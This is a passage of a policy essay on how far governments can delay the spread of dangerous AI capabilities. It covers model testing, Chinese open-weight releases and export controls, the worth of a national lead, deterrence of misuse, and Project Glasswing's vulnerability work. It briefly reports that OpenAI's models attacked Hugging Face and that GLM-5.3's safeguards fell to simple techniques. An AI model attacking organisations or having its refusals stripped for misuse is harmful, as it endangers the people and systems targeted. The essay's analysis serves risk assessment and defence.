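Anthropic's third proposed measure would make such decisions less arbitrary by requiring tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. Testers would try to get dangerous help from a model before its release, and if they succeeded, the developer would have to fix the problem or hold the model back. Amodei thinks this is close to a consensus, because the administration has moved toward testing and industry proposals would cover the most capable models from any country.

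Voluntary testing has a mixed record, and a test delays a dangerous model only if someone has the power to act on the result. The British and American institutes' results on Kimi K3 didn't stop Moonshot from publishing it. Zhipu spent two extra weeks working on GLM-5.3, but simple techniques could get past its safeguards.

An open model also needs a harder test than a closed one. Its users can retrain it, so testers have to find out what it can do after someone has removed its refusals. Özcan and colleagues propose tiered release, with the degree of openness based on a rigorous risk assessment. Some training methods might make more openness safe. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training, and the work on filtering biological data out of training sets has the same aim.

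Lawmakers must also decide which models to test, and compute is becoming a poor way to choose them. McCandlish said the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's models attacked the company, fell outside the rules because they relied only on a threshold of 10^26 operations. Since June Anthropic has proposed 10^25 instead. Anthropic says this might affect it more than most other developers because it believes it trains models more efficiently. A lower threshold will need lowering again if algorithms keep improving, so McCandlish also wants regulators to look at what models can do.

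The largest gap is geographical. Amodei says testing would have to be global to be effective, and that China might agree to it, at least for biological weapons, because they threaten China too.

### The summer debate over Chinese open models

Kimi K3's release in July 2026 led some American officials to look for ways to act directly against Chinese open models. According to Tech Policy Press, they suggested that export controls and other restrictions were coming in retaliation for distillation. Amodei cites reports of a plan to ban American companies from using the models.

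Technology companies answered with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which Microsoft (2026) also published. The signatories argue that the test of American leadership will be whether open AI spreads into every sector of the economy, and that one frontier model can't achieve this. They write that open weights increase competition, let customers control their data, and keep them from depending on a single supplier. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that developers lose control of weights once they release them. Both companies have a commercial interest in open weights, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Microsoft rents them computing power.

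Anthropic has the opposite interest, because cheap open models compete with Claude, yet it also rejected a ban. Amodei argues that bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. For example, a hospital in Ohio would obey a ban and delete its copy of GLM-5.3, while a ransomware gang abroad would keep its copy and use it to attack the hospital. The ban might even help the gang, because defenders use the same models, as Hugging Face did in July.

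A ban is easier to justify as economic pressure. If American companies stopped building on Chinese models, Chinese laboratories would lose some influence and some paying customers, and might have less reason to publish. Sanctions could also deter distillation by making it expensive. But these effects would take time and depend on other countries, because Chinese laboratories have plenty of users elsewhere, and they would not affect the copies that attackers already have.

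Amodei agreed with much of the letter, including its call for targeted legal and commercial action on distillation. He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he fears it would help attackers more, because an attacker with a sufficiently capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defense takes years even in the best case. He wants to settle this with tests. Tests could show what a model can do, but it is harder to measure beforehand how attackers and defenders would use it.

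Tech Policy Press takes a similar position, calling a ban on open models a terrible idea but saying the industry campaign went too far if it aimed to exempt them from requirements to reduce risk. An American requirement like this would bind Amazon and Nvidia, but not Moonshot when it publishes from Beijing. Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, so Chinese companies and their government will largely decide whether to release the next ones.

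### Whether China will keep publishing

On July 17, 2026, a day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source" (The Wire China, 2026). He also warned about the pace of AI's advance and called for security and control. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that observers have expected a crackdown on open models since DeepSeek's success in January 2025, but that the releases have continued.

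Nine days before the speech, Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models. CNAS (2026), a Washington security think tank, says the options went as far as barring public release.

On October 16 the Chinese government published draft export controls covering 23 AI technologies. They would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). AsiaOne reports that customers abroad could still use Chinese models through apps and programming interfaces. Open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The controls would not cover technology that is already public, so models like GLM-5.3 would stay available, but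 a developer might need permission to publish a future model that is good at hacking.

Opinions differ on how much the draft matters. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats it as a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open models. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke writes that Beijing isn't shutting off the supply but is making clear that it can. The ministry calls the revision routine and says it isn't aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

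China has good reasons to keep publishing most models. Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026) argue in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* that Chinese companies can afford to do so because distillation and efficient designs keep training cheap. They add that open models bring China prestige and reduce the income of American laboratories. Luong describes a loop in which wide use leads to improvements, which attract more users. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, adds a diplomatic reason. China has promised in policy documents to help developing countries build up their AI, and open models are a cheap way to keep that promise.

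These reasons apply less to the most capable models. In April 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk observed that some Chinese laboratories had begun to keep their latest weights private, and concluded that they couldn't afford to give away models that were expensive to train. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* expects some models to be open and others closed. Stanford HAI, a university institute, adds that it is uncertain whether companies can keep making money from open models, and that government support for them might not last. American measures could also encourage laboratories to keep their weights private, because a laboratory that can no longer distill cheaply has more costs to recover.

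Releases continued after the draft appeared. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, after trying to reduce the model's hacking ability. It may have tried this because of the draft, but concern about misuse or its own reputation would explain it equally well. If other laboratories do the same, and developers find a way to remove hacking ability that outsiders can't easily reverse, China could keep publishing strong general models while leaving out the most dangerous abilities.

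If Chinese companies stopped releasing their best models openly, criminals would have to wait longer for strong models, since the best open ones would then come from companies such as Mistral and Amazon. But the Chinese government might have capabilities that nobody outside could examine. Amodei, who mainly fears an authoritarian government having the strongest AI, thinks the most dangerous model may be one that a laboratory trains in secret for China's army and security services.

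### How much delay is possible

The delays on record are short. The American order kept Fable 5 from the public for 19 days, and Zhipu's own decision delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks. Cutting off compute could cause longer delays. According to Constantin, if Moonshot lost all its rented computing power, each of its major releases could be delayed by six months or more. If a cutoff delayed one release by six months at all the leading Chinese laboratories, their lag in hacking would grow from the present four to seven months to roughly 10 to 13 months. This is a guess based on one company, and it assumes that nobody else fills the gap.

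To delay the spread for longer, governments would have to restrict publication as well as chips. Beijing has drafted some of the rules it would need, and Washington has shown it can stop a closed model overnight. If both restricted publication of their most dangerous models, the public might wait well over a year for an open equivalent. Even then, more companies could develop the same capability each year as compute needs fell, and one of them might publish it from a country with no such rules.

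Governments can probably delay the next capabilities by months, and perhaps by a year or more if China takes part, so the claim that nobody can hold them back is too strong. But no government acting alone has shown that it can keep a capability from spreading for several years. None of these measures affects the open models that are already good enough to attack a poorly defended company.

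## What a lead of a few months is worth to a state

A lead of a few months can bring a state lasting gains if it uses the lead before its rivals catch up. Alvin Graylin, writing for the Asia Society, says that any advantage based on software is temporary, but the argument from spread needs the stronger claim that a few months are too short to decide who comes out ahead.

Estimates of the lag between American and Chinese models range from two to seven months. Graylin puts it at two to three. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, put it at about six, according to eWeek's *Anthropic CEO*. The British and American tests of models' hacking ability found a lag of four to seven. Six months is a fair working figure.

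### The case for a longer lead

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, argues that the United States could get a much longer lead than this, and that 12 to 24 months "may be possible" if the government acts soon. Chinese laboratories have excellent researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, but they are short of chips. Anthropic cites a projection that Huawei, China's main chip designer, will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. On this account, Chinese companies would fall behind if Washington stopped them from smuggling or renting American chips and from distilling American models. In Anthropic's favorable scenario, China does not match the best American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030.

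Anthropic rejects the idea that the race has a finish line. It warns that, despite such a lead, China could still gain the advantage by using slightly weaker models sooner in its economy and security services.

The forecast has drawn both agreement and scorn. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, written by a former evangelical, compares the company's certainty about China to religious dogma. A lead of this length wouldn't be new. Graylin says the gap was once 12 to 14 months but shrank while the United States was tightening its chip controls. On the rough estimate given earlier, cutting Chinese companies off from rented chips might lengthen their lag in hacking to between 10 and 13 months, which only just reaches the bottom of Anthropic's range.

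Some critics of the controls expect them to gain even more time. Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, says restricting chip sales gives American companies "a handful of years". She still thinks the policy has shown its limits, because China will reach advanced AI sooner or later, but the years before then still have some value.

### Having a model and having the chips to run it

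A better argument for an American advantage concerns chips more than models. Colin Kahl, in Foreign Affairs, estimates that American companies control about 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies about 10%. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts the ratio at about nine to one and argues that this is America's real advantage, rather than a few months of research. If Parrack is right, comparing models is mostly the wrong way to measure the race.

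Whoever obtains a model's weights still needs chips for every copy they want to run. Suppose both countries have the same model, and each copy needs 20 chips, roughly what Kimi K3 requires. Suppose also that the United States has a million chips free to run it and China has a seventh as many. The United States could then run 50,000 copies and China about 7,000.

How much the American advantage matters depends on the job. If searching a fixed body of military software for flaws would take one copy a million hours, the Americans would finish in 20 hours and the Chinese in about six days, a difference that would decide few wars. In work with no natural end, such as research or running factories and offices, the United States would get seven times as much done every day. Breaking into a single network may take only one copy, so the advantage would hardly matter there.

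The ratio also overstates what the US government could do quickly. The chips belong to competing companies, which use many of them to serve customers. If five American companies held equal shares of the 70%, each would have 14% of the world's compute, not much more than a Chinese project that pooled all of China's 10%. One objection Parrack lists to the compute argument is that China might pool its chips while the United States couldn't.

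China also doesn't have to wait long before it can afford any particular use of AI. If the cost of a fixed capability falls 13-fold a year, as Roodman and Bye found on their benchmarks, work that would take all of America's compute today would fit on China's in about nine months. If the cost only halves each year, that would take nearly three years. Either way, the United States could be doing far more by then. A large advantage in compute therefore helps most where the amount of AI work matters, and can help even if both countries have equally good models.

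### How long a state has a capability to itself

After a company finishes training a model, an army still has to approve it, connect it to its own systems and train people to use it before the government benefits. Graylin writes that accreditation for secret American military networks can take more than 12 months. He cites reports that the planners of the US operations against Iran in 2026 used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then 20 months old, because approval was too slow. Anthropic released that model in June 2024, which roughly fits the stated age, but the claim that planners used it rests on those reports. Graylin also says that Chinese government agencies face far fewer testing delays.

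Anthropic expects much faster use, saying in its May paper that a government controlling a new military capability in AI can field it "in weeks, not years". The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic is describing what the Chinese government could do and Graylin is describing what the Pentagon does. The speed probably also depends on the capability. A hacking team can start using a better model at once, but a drone force needs aircraft, spare parts and trained crews.

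Some simple arithmetic shows how these delays affect a lead. The time a state has a capability to itself in the field is

exclusive use = rival's lag + rival's fielding delay − own fielding delay

The figures in the table are invented, apart from the rough basis for the six-month lag and the delays of one and 12 months.

| Rival's lag (months) | Rival's fielding delay | Own fielding delay | Exclusive use |
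|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 12 | None |
| 6 | 12 | 12 | 6 months |
| 6 | 1 | 12 | None; the rival fields it 5 months earlier |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 11 months |
| 24 | 6 | 12 | 18 months |
| 24 | 12 | 12 | 24 months |

With a lag of six months, an army that is slow to field a new capability can lose the whole lead before using it. In the third row, which combines Graylin's figure for the United States with Anthropic's for China, the country that invented the capability fields it second. A lag of 24 months leaves a long period of exclusive use even if the rival's army is quicker. The longer lead that Anthropic describes would therefore be worth having, if the United States could get it.

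Cutting a month from the approval process also gains as much time as adding a month to the rival's lag. Reducing the American delay from 12 months to one would give the armed forces as much extra time as stretching China's lag from six months to 17. Reducing the delay may well be easier, because Washington controls its own approval process, though some of that time is spent on testing that a careful army would want anyway.

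A lead of a few months in reaching AGI matters little if deploying it takes years. Karl Mueller, in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), assumes that armies and economies will need more than a few years to integrate AGI widely. If one country takes three years and the other five, the two-year difference is four times as long as a six-month lag. For this reason, Mueller suggests that China might choose to be a "fast follower". It could let the Americans reach AGI first, try to steal the results, and count on being better at using them.

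The lag in the formula, though, may differ from the lag that testers measure between public models. A government could commission a military model and never publish it, so competitors couldn't distill it by sending it questions. This is a gap in the argument from spread, which relies heavily on what companies choose to publish or sell.

Secrecy might not protect a lead, because spies could take the weights and researchers elsewhere could find the same methods. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, doubts that American projects will be secure enough to stop China from following their technical progress. To have anything worth hiding, a military laboratory would also have to do better than the commercial ones or build on a commercial model, and weaker rivals to that model are already public.

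### When progress speeds up

The formula gives a lead in months, but what a state can do with that lead depends on how quickly AI is improving. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the length of task models can reliably complete on their own now doubles about every four months, down from every seven. If a state's fielded model is *m* months ahead of its rival's and the doubling time is *d* months, its model can complete tasks 2^(*m*/*d*) times as long.

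| Months ahead in the field | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.8 times as long | 2.8 times as long |
| 12 | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 24 | 11 times | 64 times |

At the faster rate, a state six months ahead might have a model that can do a 12-hour job when its rival's model can do only a job of about four hours. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also finds that the best score on its index of general capabilities rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two.

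Faster progress also makes delay more damaging. An army that takes 12 months to approve a model is using one that can handle tasks only an eighth as long as the newest model can, and if its rival fields models sooner, the rival gets the advantage shown in the table. The multiples also don't measure how useful it is to handle longer tasks. Once both sides' models can do a job, being able to do one eight times as long may add little.

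Delaney stresses that the size of the capability gap is what matters, and that China is unlikely to lose its power if its AI always stays nearly as good as America's. People who expect a decisive strategic advantage are counting on automated research to widen the gap.

Anthropic's evidence shows that the automation has begun, at least in part. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its own software, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly exaggerates the gain in productivity. In March its research staff estimated that they were producing about four times as much as they would have without AI, and the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Anthropic also regularly tests how much Claude can speed up code that trains a small model. Claude Mythos Preview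 made the code about 52 times as fast, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. People still choose which problems to work on and judge which results to trust.

Mythos Preview prompted an argument about whether AI was speeding up its own development. *Over eight months of progress in two* treats the model as at least half a year of normal progress made in two months, and possibly the start of a faster trend. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, doubts that an algorithmic feedback loop explains the jump. Anthropic had been behind on the same index and may simply have caught up, and it may also have used an unusually large amount of compute on this model. These were good reasons for caution in the spring, but later evidence counts against Todd's view. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI has advanced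 "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI is helping to build the next generation.

Faster research doesn't by itself lengthen a lead. Suppose AI makes American research four times as fast, and a Chinese laboratory reaches the same point six months later. In those six months the Americans do what used to be 24 months of work. If the Chinese laboratory then also works four times as fast, it covers the same ground in six months. It is still six months behind, although the gap in ability is four times as large.

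The lag grows if the follower's research stays slower. If the Chinese laboratory has fewer chips and its research only doubles in speed, it needs 12 months to cover the ground the Americans covered in six. Its lag grows from six months to 12, and then to 18 after the next equal stretch. So how much a lead compounds depends at least as much on the difference in compute as on the head start. Anthropic similarly argues that more compute allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms. A follower that steals the leader's research model, or distills a good copy of it, can shorten these delays, but it still needs chips to run the experiments.

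So far the hacking test results seem to fit the first case, in which both sides speed up, because the lag held steady while the gap in ability grew. That could change if AI takes over much more of the research, because the side with more chips would then in effect have many more researchers.

### The four years of the atomic monopoly

Graylin's main historical evidence against a lasting lead is that America's nuclear monopoly lasted just four years, from the first American atomic test in July 1945 to the first Soviet one in August 1949. But the United States stayed far ahead after the monopoly ended. By common estimates, it had about 300 nuclear weapons in 1950, while the Soviet Union had about five. Similarly, the first Chinese model to match an American one would show that China knows how to build such a model, but the United States might still have far more of the resources needed to use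 that knowledge.

The monopoly was also less useful than one might expect, since it didn't stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948, when the United States had only a few dozen bombs. This supports Graylin's broader point that a country doesn't automatically get its way by being the only one with a weapon.

The four-year American nuclear monopoly is probably too generous a guide to how long an AI lead might last. Soviet spies had the design of the American plutonium bomb by 1945, but Soviet engineers still had to build reactors and produce the plutonium. A spy who steals a model's weights gets the finished product, and a country with enough suitable chips could run it almost immediately. Graylin himself says that software is much harder to secure than fissile material. The closest thing to plutonium in AI is compute, and China already has a good deal of it.

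### Whether a lead could overcome nuclear deterrence

A decisive advantage over China would have to overcome its nuclear weapons, and James Fearon argues in his chapter for Perry World House that AGI is unlikely to provide one. In his account, nuclear weapons changed war because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and a far smaller arsenal than the United States, yet its weapons make an invasion too dangerous, and American superiority has not forced it to give them up. To overcome this kind of deterrence, a state with AGI would need either to destroy all its enemy's nuclear weapons at once or to stop almost all of them from reaching their targets.

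The first would mean destroying submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at the same time, after finding them all. Suppose the enemy has 100 launchers and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each. The attacker would destroy all of them only 37% of the time (0.99^100). Even at 99.9% each, it would fail about one time in ten. Fearon adds that nobody could rehearse such an attack, so even a very intelligent system would struggle to estimate its odds reliably. The enemy could also use decoys to make the attack harder.

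A cyberattack might get around this arithmetic by disabling every launcher through one flaw. Fearon answers that states can keep nuclear command systems physically separate from other networks and use codes on paper. If an attack did disable these systems, its effects would probably wear off, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Even a perfect missile defense would not stop an enemy from sending weapons by sea or smuggling them into the country, as Ukraine did with the drones it used to attack airfields deep inside Russia.

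Others think this underestimates what superintelligence could do. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* says the first country to have it might gain a "wonder weapon" able to disable any enemy's command systems. Fearon doubts arguments based on something nobody can yet define. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being unlikely, and that people guessing at a superintelligence's methods may be like gorillas guessing how humans would defeat them. Fearon accepts that his argument would fail if AI could control people's minds.

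Fearon's case is more convincing against a lead of six months than against one of two years in a period of very fast progress. Hunting submarines and shooting down missiles take sensors, interceptors and ships, which factories can't produce in a few months however good the design. But his countermeasures, such as smuggling routes and new delivery systems, also take time, so they wouldn't help a government that recognized the threat only a week before an attack. A lead of a few months would bring a decisive advantage only if AI sped up research enormously, the leader turned the results into working weapons almost at once, and the other side failed to protect even a few dozen warheads. That can't be ruled out, but it is a poor reason to expect a short lead to bring victory in this sense.

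### What a few months can buy

A short lead matters more in limited wars. Fearon thinks early users of better AI may be able to take or hold territory that nobody would fight a nuclear war over, and he compares this to Azerbaijan's use of drones in Nagorno-Karabakh. He also thinks AI-guided targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan if China had it first, and that the defender would benefit from time to adapt. A few months of exclusive use could matter a great deal if they fell during such a war, but the leader can't count on that because wars aren't usually timed to software releases. To keep a lasting military lead, it would need to repeat the advantage with each new generation of AI.

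A short lead matters much less for winning customers. Graylin reports that in 2025 the most used model in Cursor, a popular programming tool, changed nearly every month, so users don't seem to stay with whichever company was briefly ahead. Having enough chips to serve customers cheaply may matter more.

A state can most clearly benefit from a lead of a few months by repairing its own defenses. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software in its first weeks with selected partners. The company's May paper says that Mozilla used it to fix more security flaws in Firefox in a single month than in all of 2025. Open models that could write attacks comparably well took at least four to five months to arrive. During that time, defenders could repair flaws that a Chinese intelligence service with a similar model might otherwise have found first.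 The benefit depends on how quickly defenders install fixes. Anthropic says that companies can now find flaws faster than they can repair them, so a government might gain more by paying for repairs than by extending its lead over China by another month.

The leader could also use its lead to make its own AI safer. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei suggested that a country two years ahead might spend six months of that lead on safety. By September 2026 he thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his condition that the democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, or Chinese projects could overtake them. Under that condition, a country six months ahead could not slow down by a year.

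A lead of a few months could allow a short slowdown. Amodei has proposed that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve the next one. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports a model in which this wait delays full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. If China didn't slow down at all, a six-month lead would cover either delay, though the longer one would use up most of it. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any lead the United States has, and would therefore probably require an agreement with China.

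## Why a national lead does not stop misuse by others

In his July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei distinguished two dangers that people often merge in discussing an AI race. His main fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. He also worries, though less, that people anywhere will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks.

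An American lead bears directly on his fear of China, because a military balance depends on how the two sides' AI compares. But a ransomware gang that attacks a hospital with GLM-5.3 only needs a model good enough to get past the hospital's defenses, so it makes no difference to the gang that OpenAI has a much better one. Helen Toner, in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this the difference between frontier targets and fixed-capability targets. A government that wants to stay ahead of China cares about the frontier, which keeps moving, but if it wants to stop a novice from hacking the power grid, it cares about a fixed level of ability, which gets cheaper to reach every year.

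People who want a national lead can still reply that a powerful country can deter attackers, or that a lead gives the country's defenders time to prepare.

### Deterring states and deterring everyone else

Deterrence works when attackers expect to lose more from retaliation than they would gain from attacking. The victim has to be able to identify the attackers and hurt them in return, and the attackers have to believe beforehand that it would. Governments have territory, trade and armies to lose, and they can't move away. A small terrorist group may have no known address, and its members may be willing to die. Graylin and Triolo relied on this reasoning when they wrote that China has to be careful about using AI against American interests, while rogue groups would hesitate far less.

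The contrast is one of degree, because governments are harder to deter online than it suggests. This is partly because it takes time to establish who attacked. In June 2017 Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, malware aimed at Ukraine that spread around the world and caused billions of dollars in damage. The American and British governments didn't publicly blame Russia until eight months later. Governments can also work through criminals, which makes an attack easier to deny. Punishing the criminals then leaves their sponsor unharmed, and punishing the sponsor requires some proof that it gave the orders. The spread of AI will probably make attackers harder to identify, because if hundreds of groups can carry out an attack that once took a spy agency, the skill involved no longer narrows the list of suspects.

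Many criminals have something to lose. A gang that lives off ransoms has money and servers to protect, and it depends on a host government that could turn against it. In May 2021, a ransomware attack by the gang DarkSide led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a major fuel pipeline on the US East Coast. American investigators recovered most of the bitcoin the company had paid, and the gang announced that it was disbanding, although security researchers think some members soon returned under another name. In January 2022, Russia arrested members of another gang, REvil, after an American request.

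But having something to lose doesn't always restrain a group. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had thousands of followers, businesses and considerable property when it released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than a dozen people. It reportedly did so to disrupt expected police raids, so the threat of punishment may have hastened the attack.

Partial deterrence is useful against ordinary cybercrime because every gang that gives up means fewer victims. It is much less reassuring against a weapon that could kill millions. Suppose 1,000 groups could build such a weapon, and the threat of retaliation had an independent 99.9% chance of stopping each one. The chance that at least one would attack is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. With ten groups, it would be about 1%. The risk therefore depends heavily on how many groups have the capability.

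A lead in AI adds little to the threat of retaliation. The United States can already arrest, sanction or bomb most groups it can find. Better AI might help investigators find them, but their preparations are hard to notice when they run a downloaded model. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* warns that when capable models run on local hardware, companies can no longer detect attempts to use them for weapons of mass destruction.

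### Who loses when a company withholds a model

The reply that a lead gives defenders time is better. AISI describes the lag in hacking ability as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare before attackers can get equivalent models without safeguards.

Defenders gain time to prepare when a company shares a model with them while withholding it from the public. A national lead contributes to this only indirectly. If an American company published the weights of the world's best model, the United States might still be ahead in research and chips, but defenders would have no time to prepare. A Chinese company that withheld its best model from the public and shared it with the people who maintain important software would give them as much time as an American company that did the same.

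Withholding a model also keeps it from many defenders. Commey models this effect with three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as spy agencies and large criminal groups, can steal a model, distill it or develop their own. Distributed defenders, the many programmers and organizations that keep software safe, usually lack those options. Opportunistic attackers have little skill or money and act only if a capable model is easy to get.

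In Commey's baseline, adversaries obtain an adequate substitute at a rate of 0.95 a year, so they wait 1.05 years on average. Defenders obtain one at a rate of 0.70 a year and wait 1.43 years on average. Both rates are illustrative. Commey also discounts the future at a rate *ρ* of 0.35 a year, so access a year from now counts about 70% (e^(−0.35)) as much as access today.

If a group gets a model after *T* years and keeps it forever, its access is worth e^(−*ρT*)/*ρ* discounted years. Averaging this over all the possible waits for a group with rate *λ* gives the formula in Commey's Proposition 1:

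discounted access = *λ* / (*ρ*(*λ* + *ρ*))

For adversaries, this is 0.95 / (0.35 × 1.30), or 2.09 years. If the company had published the model immediately, every group would have had 1/0.35, or 2.86 years. The table also includes opportunistic attackers, who are assumed to have almost no chance of finding a substitute.

| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Discounted access if the company withholds the model | Access lost through withholding |
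|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 1.05 years | 2.09 years | 0.77 years |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 1.90 years | 0.95 years |
| Opportunistic attackers | Very long | Almost none | Almost 2.86 years |

Withholding the model harms defenders more than it harms sophisticated adversaries, and it leaves those adversaries about two months (0.18 years) ahead. This happens whenever adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do. Commey also gives an example in which defenders find substitutes much faster, at a rate of 1.5 against 0.2 for adversaries. After a year, 82% of adversaries but only 22% of defenders would still lack a substitute, so publishing the model would mostly help adversaries.

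Even with the baseline rates, Proposition 1 isn't an argument for publishing everything, because withholding has by far its largest effect on opportunistic attackers. There may be many of them, and together they can do a lot of harm. Also, once a developer publishes a model, nobody can recall the copies if it turns out to be more dangerous than expected. Commey treats this as a one-time loss, which is larger if the developer publishes the model with minimal restrictions.

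When Commey combines all these effects, the best policy under the baseline assumptions is to give the model to selected defenders first and publish it with safeguards 1.7 years later. Publishing it with safeguards at once is a close second, and permanent control is third. Commey then tries 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Permanent control is best in 18% of them, but this rises to 38% in the quarter of combinations with the most opportunistic misuse and falls to 2.5% in the quarter with the least. These percentages depend heavily on the range of assumptions Commey chose to try, so they are more useful for showing what the answer depends on than for deciding what a company should do.

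Commey also considers a state that already has an equivalent model. Withholding the model then does not weaken that state, and it deprives defenders of a tool. If China can already match an American model, the remaining reasons to withhold it are that others might misuse it and that nobody could recall it once it was released.

### The chance that defenders finish first

A head start helps only if defenders finish their work before adversaries get a substitute and before the public release. Let *m* be the yearly rate at which defenders put protection in place, *s* the rate at which adversaries find a substitute, and *t* the length of the head start in years. For each moment *u* in the head start, Commey multiplies the density for defenders finishing then, *m*e^(−*mu*), by the chance that adversaries are still waiting, e^(−*su*). Adding up the results from 0 to *t* gives

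chance of finishing first = *m*/(*m* + *s*) × (1 − e^(−(*m* + *s*)*t*))

The fraction is the chance that defenders would beat adversaries given unlimited time. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes within the head start.

Suppose defenders need six months on average (*m* = 2), adversaries have Commey's rate of 0.95, and the head start lasts half a year. The chance is 2/2.95 × (1 − e^(−1.475)), or 0.68 × 0.77, which is about 52%. The table gives results for other cases with the same adversaries.

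| Average time defenders need | Head start of 6 months | Head start of 12 months | No public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 32% | 44% | 51% |
| 6 months | 52% | 64% | 68% |
| 3 months | 74% | 80% | 81% |

If defenders need six months, doubling the head start from six months to a year raises their chance from 52% to 64%. Halving the time they need raises it to 74%. This strengthens the case for funding faster repairs before a longer lead.

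Moody's, the credit-rating company, found in 2026 that organizations typically take three months to patch flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting, which roughly matches the bottom row. But those flaws are the most urgent, and organizations probably take longer to patch others.

The formula describes a single typical deployment. Commey leaves out repairs that don't work, leaks from the chosen defenders, and the wide differences between organizations, some of which take years to install an update. In the model, access is all or nothing, although a weaker substitute may be enough for some attacks. The model also leaves out ways defensive work can help attackers, who can, for example, learn from a published fix where the flaw was.

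### What Project Glasswing achieved

Anthropic tried to create such a head start in April 2026. It judged Claude Mythos Preview too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a general release, and instead gave it to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. The founding partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026). In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to the original 50 or so. It predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other companies would have models of this class within six to twelve months.

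The model found flaws much faster than people could repair them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), after about six weeks the company had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had fixed 75. Someone had to reproduce each flaw, check how serious it was, write a report and then write a fix. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. By November 2, Claude models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software. Anthropic had reported 5,087 of them, and maintainers had fixed 629, or about one in eight of those reported (Anthropic, 2026). Users then had to install the fixes.

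VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower figure of 217 fixes and calls the results a failure. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) attributes the difference to how the two companies count. VulnCheck counted only the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public record, while Anthropic counted every reported flaw for which maintainers had released a fix, even if they hadn't replied to its report. Cornelißen adds that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, and that neither figure includes repairs that companies such as Microsoft make to their own products. Those repairs may be the project's main benefit, but outsiders can't count them.

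The reports also took up maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had assessed by early November, 19 weren't security flaws and six were minor flaws (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). The security expert Bruce Schneier complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details (2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic withheld them on the grounds that publishing them before a fix would help attackers.

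VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. That may be right, but exploitation would also be rare if defenders had fixed the flaws first.

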